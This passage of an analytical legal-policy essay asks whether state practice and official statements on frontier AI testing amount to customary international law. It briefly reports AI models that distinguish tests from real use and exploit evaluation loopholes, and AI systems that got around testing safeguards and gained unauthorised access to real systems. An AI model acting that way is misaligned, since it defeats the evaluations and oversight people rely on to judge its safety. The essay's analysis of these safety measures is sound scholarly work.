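The criteria for these scores come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Siméon Campos, one of the graders, was also the lead author of the proposal the criteria are based on. A company could do well by most people's standards and still score 30 percent. The authors acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

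The companies' relative scores depend less on how strict the criteria are than their absolute scores do. No company has adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion. One that did would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices together would earn 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will tolerate, partly because they rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

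Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may be more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. The frameworks' vagueness also makes them poor evidence of a shared rule, because it is hard to say that twelve companies follow the same practice when nobody can predict what a company will do under its own framework.

### Promises and conduct

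The claim that developers test their models before release needs records of tests. A framework can show only that a company planned them.

Anthropic has published an unusually frank comparison of its practice with its policy. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed several lapses, which are recorded in its change log (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and its new policy extended the interval between evaluations to six months. Someone who had read only the original policy would have overestimated how often and how thoroughly Anthropic tested its models.

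Other conduct roughly matches what the frameworks had led people to expect. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Outsiders have also begun to check. In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

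Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer may therefore run every test it promised and still miss a dangerous capability.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers understood this as a pledge to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment.

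Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while its competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation hadn't yet arisen. Williams and Freund report a second reason, that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

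The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will keep its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a well-resourced state from stealing model weights, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it doesn't regard as hard commitments.

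How much changed depends on how firm the pledge was. The first version already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second also allowed it when a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, argues in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but admits it was easy to get the impression the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression. They reacted negatively at first but became more positive, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not have kept.

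Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, was the policy's fifth version in less than five months. Many of the changes were minor, but the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons changed enough that the same test result could cross one version of it and not the other. In February, the threshold applied to a model that could significantly help an expert-backed team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. By July, the model had to be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists, but the weapon needed only to be comparable to COVID-19.

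These revisions can quickly make a survey out of date. METR's 2025 comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so it counts Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting deployment and among those with conditions for halting development. Under the later version, both counts would probably fall by one. Anyone who cites METR's table as evidence of current practice has to check each framework again.

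### Can a revocable promise show a sense of obligation?

Anthropic could change its policy, but that doesn't by itself prove that it felt no obligation. Parliaments can repeal laws, and states can withdraw from many treaties. But a state leaving a treaty usually has to follow a procedure it agreed with others, and it remains bound in the meantime. Anthropic could rewrite its policy without asking another developer or a government.

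Anthropic's explanation suggests that it didn't think it had a duty to pause. A company that did would be expected to claim an exception or argue that the duty didn't apply. Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, and it calls the policy a "voluntary framework". It also recommends that countries try to harmonise any national regulation of frontier developers, which implies that governments have yet to make a common rule.

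In any case, opinio juris has to come from states, so even executives who sincerely felt bound to test every model couldn't supply it.

The complaints about the revision are evidence of a different kind of norm. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments. That reaction is unlikely unless they had expected the company to keep its word, which suggests that a social expectation had formed around at least one developer. In Sweijs and Romansky's terms, this expectation is a "small n" norm. The episode would be relevant to customary international law only if a government had objected that the United States was failing in an international duty by letting Anthropic drop the pledge.

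A law can make revisions to safety frameworks more visible without preventing them. S.B. 53 allows a developer to make a material change to its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. California then enforces the new version, so a developer can lower the standard the state holds it to as long as the framework still covers the required topics.

### The best case for the frameworks

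The strongest argument for using company frameworks as evidence is that developers worked out capability thresholds, tests and conditions for release before governments wrote similar requirements into law. Stelling and colleagues observe that when one company commits to a measure, its competitors can no longer argue convincingly that the measure is impractical, and legislators can point to a working example. An analyst who ignored the frameworks would miss how the content of S.B. 53 and the EU Code developed. The frameworks' influence also outlasts later revisions, since California still requires large developers to publish their thresholds however Anthropic changes its own policy.

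Company practice can also influence law through the courts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts consider customs and standards when deciding whether someone took reasonable care. If most leading developers test for biological risks before release, a developer that skipped the test could find it harder to defend itself after an accident, and a court judgment against it would be state practice.

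But the same area of law shows why a common practice isn't a legal standard. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly did without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could follow every practice common among its competitors and still be negligent. A judge in such a case would also be applying domestic law, and wouldn't need to consider whether the United States owes other countries anything.

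Counting frameworks also overstates how many companies reached the same view independently. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's, and they worry that some will now use Anthropic's revision of its framework as an excuse to weaken their commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to competitors, which could let them all lower their standards together. Influence between companies can also raise standards, since Anthropic has promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they prove more effective and cost about the same.

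The evidence is also limited geographically. Nine of the twelve companies on METR's list are American or belong to an American group, and the others come from South Korea, Canada and the UAE. The list includes no Chinese companies, so it would provide no evidence about China even if company conduct could stand in for state practice.

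## What governments have declared, signed and refused

A government that believes it has a legal duty can state this most clearly in a text addressed to other governments. Ministers who sign an international declaration know that foreign lawyers will read it, whereas domestic lawmakers mostly have voters in mind. Official statements are therefore the most direct evidence of what states accept as law. They still need careful reading, because governments readily sign texts that nobody can enforce.

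### How to read an official statement

Treaties say that each party "shall" do something, while in political texts governments "encourage", "recognise" or "welcome" it, and drafters usually choose these verbs deliberately. The US State Department's guidance on non-binding documents advises drafters to avoid "shall" and "agree" and to use phrases like "intend to" instead. Even "must" does not always refer to a legal duty. Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech* reports that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, urged the United States, China and France to cooperate on AI, saying "We must join forces to ensure adequate regulation". He was describing what he thought necessary, and nothing in the remark suggests that he thought the law required it.

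It also matters whom a demand addresses. If governments declare that companies must test their models, they make a demand of companies but accept no duty themselves.

Most AI declarations mention international law, usually to affirm that AI should comply with it. Such statements confirm existing law and don't add a duty to test.

An analyst then has to look at which states joined and how. The UN General Assembly adopts many resolutions without a vote, which shows only that no state insisted on voting. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered a long series of resolutions declaring the use of these weapons illegal. It accepted that resolutions can be evidence of opinio juris, depending on their content and the conditions in which states adopted them. But several of these had drawn many negative votes and abstentions, and the Court held that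 the resolutions fell short of establishing a rule.

### The texts of 2023 to 2025

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. They affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing. This is strong language for a text that both the United States and China endorsed, but it places the responsibility on developers, and the governments added that their own policies might differ according to national circumstances and law.

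The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from the same autumn, advises developers to evaluate risks before and after release, using internal and independent external tests, and to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents". The code is voluntary, and the G7 left each jurisdiction to implement it in its own way.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, where companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a separate statement. They acknowledged a role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of models developed in their jurisdictions. This concerns what states do, but the ministers didn't accept a duty to promote such evaluations. China took part in the summit but didn't sign the statement.

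In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American proposal on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. The resolution encourages member states to promote testing before deployment and ways for users and third parties to report incidents. It also calls on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. So the drafters were willing to invoke law where they thought a legal duty existed, and they chose not to do so for testing. A few months later, the Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal, also without a vote, that was mainly about helping developing countries build AI capacity.

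The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 produced a statement with more signatories and vaguer wording. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs. In the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office, 2025), the signatories made it a priority to ensure that AI is "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they also underlined "the need for a global reflection" on governance. Neither passage requires governments to mandate testing.

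China and India signed the statement in Paris, as Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reported, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough to address harder questions about national security. The United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. A table listing both countries as "refused" would hide that Britain wanted the text to go further on security, while the United States thought it went too far on other matters.

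### A treaty that requires tests "where appropriate"

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI has the firmest wording of these texts. In February 2025, BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* described it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI and counted eleven countries and the EU among its signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom signed in September 2024.

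Under Article 16 of the treaty, each party "shall" adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, those measures must require testing before a system is first used. This brings the treaty closer than any of the declarations to a rule that states must require testing. Article 25 also obliges the parties to exchange information, as appropriate, about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

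The words "where appropriate" in Article 16 leave each government a lot of discretion over testing. The convention applies mainly to public authorities and those acting for them, and each party decides how to address the risks from other private companies. It also exempts activities that protect national security. A government could rely on Article 16 to require a test of whether a model helps terrorists make a pathogen, since such a model would plainly endanger the right to life, but the convention doesn't single out models with that capability.

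A state that signs a treaty usually expresses an intention to consider joining it, and takes on the treaty's duties only by ratifying it. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The United States signed under the Biden administration, so its signature is weak evidence of the current administration's views.

Even widespread ratification wouldn't prove a custom, since the parties would presumably be applying the convention, as in *North Sea*. Better evidence would be a government outside the convention requiring tests and citing its Article 16 as a statement of general law.

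### The September 2026 call

On September 21, 2026, Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched a joint appeal, two months after the Hugging Face breach. The full text appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It begins with AI's benefits and then warns of "serious risks to safety and security", citing recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and people must develop and use it in line with international law. The leaders then make three demands:

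1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should work together on common standards, become more open, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", and make sure that every region can draw on scientific expertise and evaluations it can trust.
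3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross certain thresholds.

The first endorsers were 22 leaders:

- the prime ministers of Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and Spain, and Germany's chancellor
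- the presidents of Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova and South Africa
- the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- Finland's president and its prime minister
- Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission

These 22 people represent 20 countries and the Commission. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, or Finland may have been counted twice. On September 23, Karadeglija (2026), in the Canadian Press article *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, still reported 20 countries.

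Von der Leyen's signature doesn't count as an endorsement by all 27 EU member states. Only eight had endorsed the call at its launch, and France was not one of them. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India were also absent, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted.

The word "mandatory" in the first demand is ambiguous. The leaders asked companies to develop protocols that include mandatory tests, so a company could comply by making tests compulsory under its own rules. Many signatories probably had legislation in mind, but they didn't ask governments to pass any. For customary international law, the lack of a request to governments matters more than the word "mandatory", because the candidate rule is about what states must do.

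News reports also interpret the phrase "shared reporting" differently, and the call's wording allows both interpretations. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, it means that governments should report serious incidents to each other. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* refers to "shared reporting methods", which could mean only a common form that companies send to their own regulators. The call would be evidence of an expectation that states warn each other under the first interpretation, but of harmonised domestic rules under the second.

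Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, explained his support by writing that because AI risks cross borders, "effective safeguards will require international cooperation". News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. States created that agency by negotiating a statute and joining it, so the comparison suggests a future agreement. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal itself isn't binding and creates no global testing regime.

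The signatories' domestic records are also uneven. Canada's main AI bill had failed by early 2025. When reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading the international effort, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots, and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. South Korea, one of the few countries with a law close to the candidate testing rule, wasn't among the first endorsers. The states calling for safeguards therefore only partly overlap with those requiring them, which makes it harder to combine the call and national laws into a single custom.

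### The Paris Call of November 2026

Seven weeks later, on November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives, researchers and others, most of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six states signed it: France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had already endorsed the September appeal. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), but Google and Meta did not.

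The Paris Call goes into more detail than the September text. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that governments, developers and researchers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, in a shared public repository. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways of shutting them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

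The signatories promised to strengthen early warning and notification of incidents, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on them. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes the text's reference to "serious cyber and AI control incidents". The subject is close to that of a rule requiring states to warn each other, closer than anything in the national reporting laws. But the promise to study a mechanism suggests that the signatories don't think they have one yet.

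Several features of the Paris Call suggest that its signatories meant it as a political commitment rather than a legal one. Companies signed the same text as states, which would be odd for an agreement under international law. The Dutch government lists it as a "diplomatic statement" in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The text uses the language of obligation, including "our collective responsibility to protect citizens", but applies it to states and companies together and cites no law. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

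Some participants did not sign, so attendance is not evidence of consent. Global News names Japan among the endorsers, but the German news agency report dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists it as a participant and not as a signatory. Britain, Sierra Leone and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also took part without signing. Macron, the host, wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", but his account can't establish what the non-signatories accepted.

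The statements of those guests are better evidence. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and planned to put AI near the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported exchanges between countries on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That view is compatible with a general duty to assess frontier models, but probably not with a duty to assess them in a particular way. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has also published a more commercial text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, whose signatories want an approach to AI that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation".

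| Text | What it contains on testing | Who is to act | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | Developers | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Evaluation before and after release | Developers, voluntarily | Endorsed, as a G7 member | Not a G7 member |
| General Assembly resolution (March 2024) | Encouragement to promote tests before deployment | States and others | Proposed it | Joined the consensus |
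| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | A role in promoting outside evaluations | Governments | Endorsed | Did not sign |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Parties "shall" require tests "where appropriate" | States that ratify | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | No specific demand | Nobody specified | Refused | Signed |
| September call (2026) | "Mandatory" tests within safety protocols | Companies | Did not sign | Did not sign |
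| Paris Call (2026) | A common framework for evaluation | Governments, developers and researchers | Took part but did not sign | Did not sign |

### Does asking for a rule mean that none exists?

People seldom call for a rule they believe is already in force. If the September signatories had thought the United States was legally obliged to require tests, they could have cited the Hugging Face breach to complain that it hadn't. They mention AI systems breaking into real computers but accuse no government of failing in a duty. They ask UN members to "explore" an institution, which is language people use at the start of a negotiation.

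The International Court of Justice drew a similar inference in 1996. The General Assembly had asked states year after year to conclude a convention banning the use of nuclear weapons. The Court took these requests as a sign that a large part of the international community wanted a specific ban as a step towards disarmament. It did not find that customary law already contained such a ban.

However, states may ask for a treaty even when the law already exists, to settle the details of a rule or to add courts and inspectors. In 1946 the General Assembly affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law, and in the same resolution it started the drafting of a convention against it. Neither the September call nor the Paris Call contains a similar affirmation that international law already requires testing or incident reports.

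Matthias Spielkamp, of the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued that governments could already hold AI companies to account by enforcing European legislation and laws against hacking. The call for new international rules may therefore reflect a failure to use existing law rather than a legal vacuum. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI is unregulated, but the laws he had in mind are European and domestic, and they don't show that one state owes another a duty to test.

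A more hopeful reading is that the call marks the beginning of a sense of duty. In the same 1996 opinion, the Court described the international opposition to nuclear weapons as "nascent opinio juris", so it accepted that legal conviction can develop gradually. Twenty governments have told companies that they expect tests before release, and six have promised to strengthen incident notification. If they repeat these demands in firmer terms, pass laws that refer to them and object when other states fall short, later lawyers may well date the norm from 2026.

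The history of space law offers some support for this. The General Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space in 1963, and a treaty followed within four years. But states described those principles as legal from the start, and both countries then launching satellites supported the declaration. The September call had neither advantage. For now, it is evidence that its signatories share a political expectation, and perhaps that they would like to have a legal one.

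### What the United States has rejected

American officials have objected sometimes to regulating AI too heavily and sometimes to international control over it. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive" regulation could kill a growing industry. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. At the General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected any attempt to construct a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. A few days earlier, he had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

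Kratsios and Trump mainly objected to a world AI authority. A government can oppose such an authority and still accept that it must require tests at home, because states follow most customary rules without a central body to administer them. If a duty to require testing became law, these speeches would be a poor basis for claiming an exemption as a persistent objector.

Vance objected to "excessive" regulation. This is closer to the candidate rule, since a government that thinks regulation harmful presumably wouldn't accept a duty to regulate. But a persistent objector has to make clear that it opposes the rule itself, and Vance's warning leaves room for some regulation. A state that wanted to hold the United States to the rule would have a good argument that the United States never properly objected.

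To object to a legal rule, an American delegate might say that the United States doesn't consider international law to require states to make developers test their models. None of these speeches went that far. The September signatories had made a political appeal, so the United States had no legal claim to deny. If the signatories' lawyers began to cite the appeal as customary law, the United States would probably reject that claim explicitly.

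The lack of such a denial does not amount to American acceptance. Speeches hostile to regulation and global governance count against acceptance even if they don't meet the standard for persistent objection, and they may help keep a general rule from forming.

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, a week after his speech at the United Nations. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

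The accord shows that the administration doesn't oppose all oversight, which makes it harder to read the earlier speeches as a rejection of all safety measures. But a promise that is only "morally binding" isn't evidence of opinio juris, and other states can't rely on promises between companies and their own government. Like the voluntary testing framework in the June executive order, the accord is American practice in favour of the measures but against making them compulsory.

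### China's position

China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the 2025 Paris statement but did not join the Seoul ministerial statement or either of the 2026 calls. Its proposals suggest it has no objection in principle to an international AI institution. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government supported discussions within the United Nations on creating one and favoured a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk. Støre and Stubb asked for something similar three years later.

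President Xi also agreed with Macron that international governance should build on the United Nations' work and allow for flexibility, according to Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint statement on AI governance*. This preference for the UN may partly explain why China didn't join an appeal that two Nordic leaders started, though that is a guess. If that is right, China's absence reflects a disagreement about who should write the rules rather than an objection to testing.

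It doesn't amount to acceptance either. China's initiative is a policy proposal, and a government that asks for flexibility is usually trying to keep its own choices open. The announced incident channel with the United States shows that Beijing is willing to talk about dangerous failures, but Beijing hasn't committed to reporting them. If UN members start negotiating an institution, Chinese and American delegates will have to take a position on whether states "should" or "shall" require tests. The reasons they give will be much better evidence of opinio juris than their absence from the two calls.

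## Surveys of AI rules and what their selection leaves out

Someone who wants to show that states agree on frontier AI will usually cite a survey, because that is quicker than reading every law, policy and declaration. Two surveys from mid-2026 could be used this way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by CSIS, compares nine instruments, and *The Essential Convergence*, by the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai, describes the approaches of major powers. Neither was meant to prove a rule of customary international law, but people may still cite them in arguments about custom, so it matters how the two think tanks chose their cases.

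### Nine instruments in the CSIS survey

CSIS wrote mainly for US federal policymakers. It argued that state laws on frontier AI could serve as a blueprint for a federal law, and that adopting their approach wouldn't mean importing European rules. Its sample runs to June 2026 and consists of six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments that companies signed in Seoul, and Anthropic's proposal for transparency rules. CSIS chose this proposal over Google's and OpenAI's policies because Anthropic published it during the debates on the state bills to inform them.

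The "emerging global baseline" consists of the four measures that appear in all nine texts: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing a model's risks and reducing them. It excludes incident reporting, which CSIS found in most of the legislation but not consistently in the two company texts. Michigan's bill lets a developer decide whether and how to report. The baseline doesn't name testing before release either, but includes it under risk assessment, which can mean much less than a test for dangerous capabilities. Citing CSIS for a global baseline of testing and incident reporting therefore overstates its findings.

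CSIS calls the consensus "imperfect" and describes the most accepted measures as a minimum common denominator. It also notes that voices from the Global South are "conspicuously absent" from the process, and it found no clear agreement on whether outsiders must evaluate a model.

Two CSIS entries don't match the statutes. CSIS lists S.B. 53 as applying from January 2027, a year later than the correct date, and Illinois's ordinary reporting period as 15 days, but the enacted text sets it at 72 hours. The second error makes Illinois look closer to California than it is.

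### Eight powers in *The Essential Convergence*

Sundeep Waslekar, president of the Strategic Foresight Group, is the principal author of the group's 90-page report. *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China*, a press note from the ICT4Peace Foundation, which co-hosted the launch, lists eight powers: the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to the note, they are "increasingly adopting complementary approaches" to the most severe risks. It says their laws and policies "can create" convergence on safeguards such as pre-deployment evaluation and incident reporting, which leaves open how much convergence has already happened.

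The report's main purpose is to propose a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), a review in an Indian business publication, lists its five parts:

- an accord on unacceptable uses of AI
- a protocol with common standards for managing frontier risks
- an exchange for incident reports, including near misses
- an insurance facility
- a "two-key" system, under which the most dangerous scientific models would need approval from both the developer and an independent overseer

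In this project, "convergence" is a goal as well as a finding. The report presents "an essential convergence" as the solution to fragmented regulation, which implies that states have yet to achieve it. Strategic Foresight Group says in *Existential Risks* (2026) that it and the Future of Life Institute have been steering "a process of developing convergence" among countries with substantial AI capabilities since January 2025. This is reasonable work for a think tank and may do some good, but an organisation trying to bring governments together has a stake in finding that they already nearly agree.

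The group itself adds substantial caveats. Its executive summary describes several jurisdictions as "experimenting with these tools in different combinations". Founding Fuel reports the group's conclusion that AI safety governance is becoming more multipolar and isn't converging on a single regulatory model. In *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, Greminger (2026) cited the group's finding that responses so far have been "national, reactive and disjointed". In March, Fudan University (2026) published an interview with Waslekar whose abstract warned that Western and Global South countries worry about different risks and that this had hindered cooperation.

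Waslekar went further at the launch. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation, he said that "All countries prefer evaluation before deployment" and immediately added that they needed to explore common standards. Even if he was right about every government's preference, that preference would not make evaluation a duty.

### A commentary that readers can mistake for the report

The GCSP commentary on *The Essential Convergence* is a separate text, which Forbes published first. It makes bolder claims about individual countries, and some of them are wrong.

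The GCSP commentary describes Brazil and South Korea as passing laws, while the report's executive summary describes both as "developing legislative approaches". The commentary is right about South Korea, whose AI Basic Act had been in force for more than five months when the report came out, but the summary is right about Brazil, which had only a bill. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, lists the bill as a draft still going through Parliament in June 2025. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* mentions the Brazilian Senate's vote in the same sentence as the Korean parliament's passage of its Act, so a hurried reader could think both countries had passed laws.

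The commentary also credits the United Arab Emirates with a frontier risk framework, but the framework it names belongs to G42, an Abu Dhabi company. *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*, a news story in the Free Press Journal, then describes China, the UAE and the EU as introducing systems that require safety checks before deployment. In the UAE's case, this presents a company's policy as a government requirement.

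The news story cites the report as its source, but it follows the commentary almost point by point, including the suggested 72-hour reporting window. A researcher who found the same claim in the news story and the commentary might think two sources had confirmed it, when one was probably copied from the other.

### Recounting both samples

Sorting CSIS's sample by who stands behind each text, and by its legal force, makes it look a good deal smaller:

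| Instrument | Who stands behind it | Legal force | In force in June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | United States (one state) | Statute | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | United States (one state) | Statute | No, from January 2027 |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | United States (one state) | Statute | No, from January 2027 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | United States (one state) | Pending bill | No |
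| Michigan H.B. 4668 | United States (one state) | Pending bill | No |
| California S.B. 1047 | United States (one state) | Vetoed bill | Never |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | European Union | Voluntary to sign, under a binding Act | Yes |
| Seoul commitments | Companies | Voluntary | In effect, but not law |
| Anthropic's proposal | One company | None | No |

The nine instruments come from two sovereign actors, the United States and the EU, and a group of companies. One American statute and a voluntary European code were in force. In a count of state practice, the sample provides one entry for each sovereign actor.

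The eight powers are a better sample for this purpose, because each is a sovereign actor or, in the EU's case, acts for several. Here is what each had, in July 2026, to support a rule that states must require tests for catastrophic risks before release:

| Power | What it had | Binding duty in force? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duty to evaluate under the AI Act | Yes |
| South Korea | Duty to assess risks | Yes, on a generous reading |
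| China | Compulsory tests, mainly of content | Not for these risks |
| United States | Voluntary federal testing; state laws on publication | No |
| India | Voluntary guidelines | No |
| Brazil | A bill | No |
| United Arab Emirates | A company's framework | None shown |
| South Africa | Influence as a large market | None shown |

The Strategic Foresight Group includes South Africa and the UAE partly because, it argues, countries with large markets, infrastructure or procurement budgets can demand safe models even if they build none. That may be true, but such leverage counts as practice only if a country uses it.

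Two of the eight powers (25 percent) have a binding duty. If the EU's 27 members are counted separately, the eight powers comprise 34 states, and 28 of them (82 percent) are under such a duty. Those 28 states are about 15 percent of the 193 UN members. All three figures are correct, but readers learn very little from any of them unless the unit and the total are stated.

### How a selection creates agreement

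CSIS describes some of the bills it added as having a "similar structure", and its international texts as addressing "similar issues". This selection makes sense for someone looking for a template, but texts chosen for their resemblance will resemble each other whether or not AI rules in general do. Barbara Geddes showed how badly such selection can mislead in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had noticed that governments repressed trade unions in several fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, and some concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes looked at developing countries in general, the connection largely disappeared. Similarly, a search for laws on testing frontier models will miss Japan's AI Promotion Act, even though Japan's choice to legislate without a testing duty is also state practice.

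Counting draft bills as law makes the rules look stricter than they are. In July 2025, California's legislators added to S.B. 53 a duty to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. The first version of RAISE contained a similar duty, which the signed text leaves out. CSIS observes that the state bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions as they advance. If that pattern holds, most errors from counting bills as law will exaggerate what legislators eventually require, so they won't cancel out.

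When a survey counts texts, one country can raise the total on its own. If Massachusetts passed S. 2630, CSIS would count a fourth American statute, but the number of countries with a national testing duty wouldn't change. The bill would add to the American record mainly as a sign that support for the template extends beyond three states.

Broad labels can also hide differences between rules. "Assessing the risks of frontier models" describes both the Californian and European rules, but they cover different models. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above California's computing threshold in May 2026 and about eighteen above the EU's. Other estimates for Europe are higher. One way to test whether two rules match is to ask whether the same conduct could comply with one and break the other. For example, a developer that never examined its model for large-scale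 manipulation could comply with California's rules but break the EU's. In such a case, a survey can report agreement only on the weaker duty.

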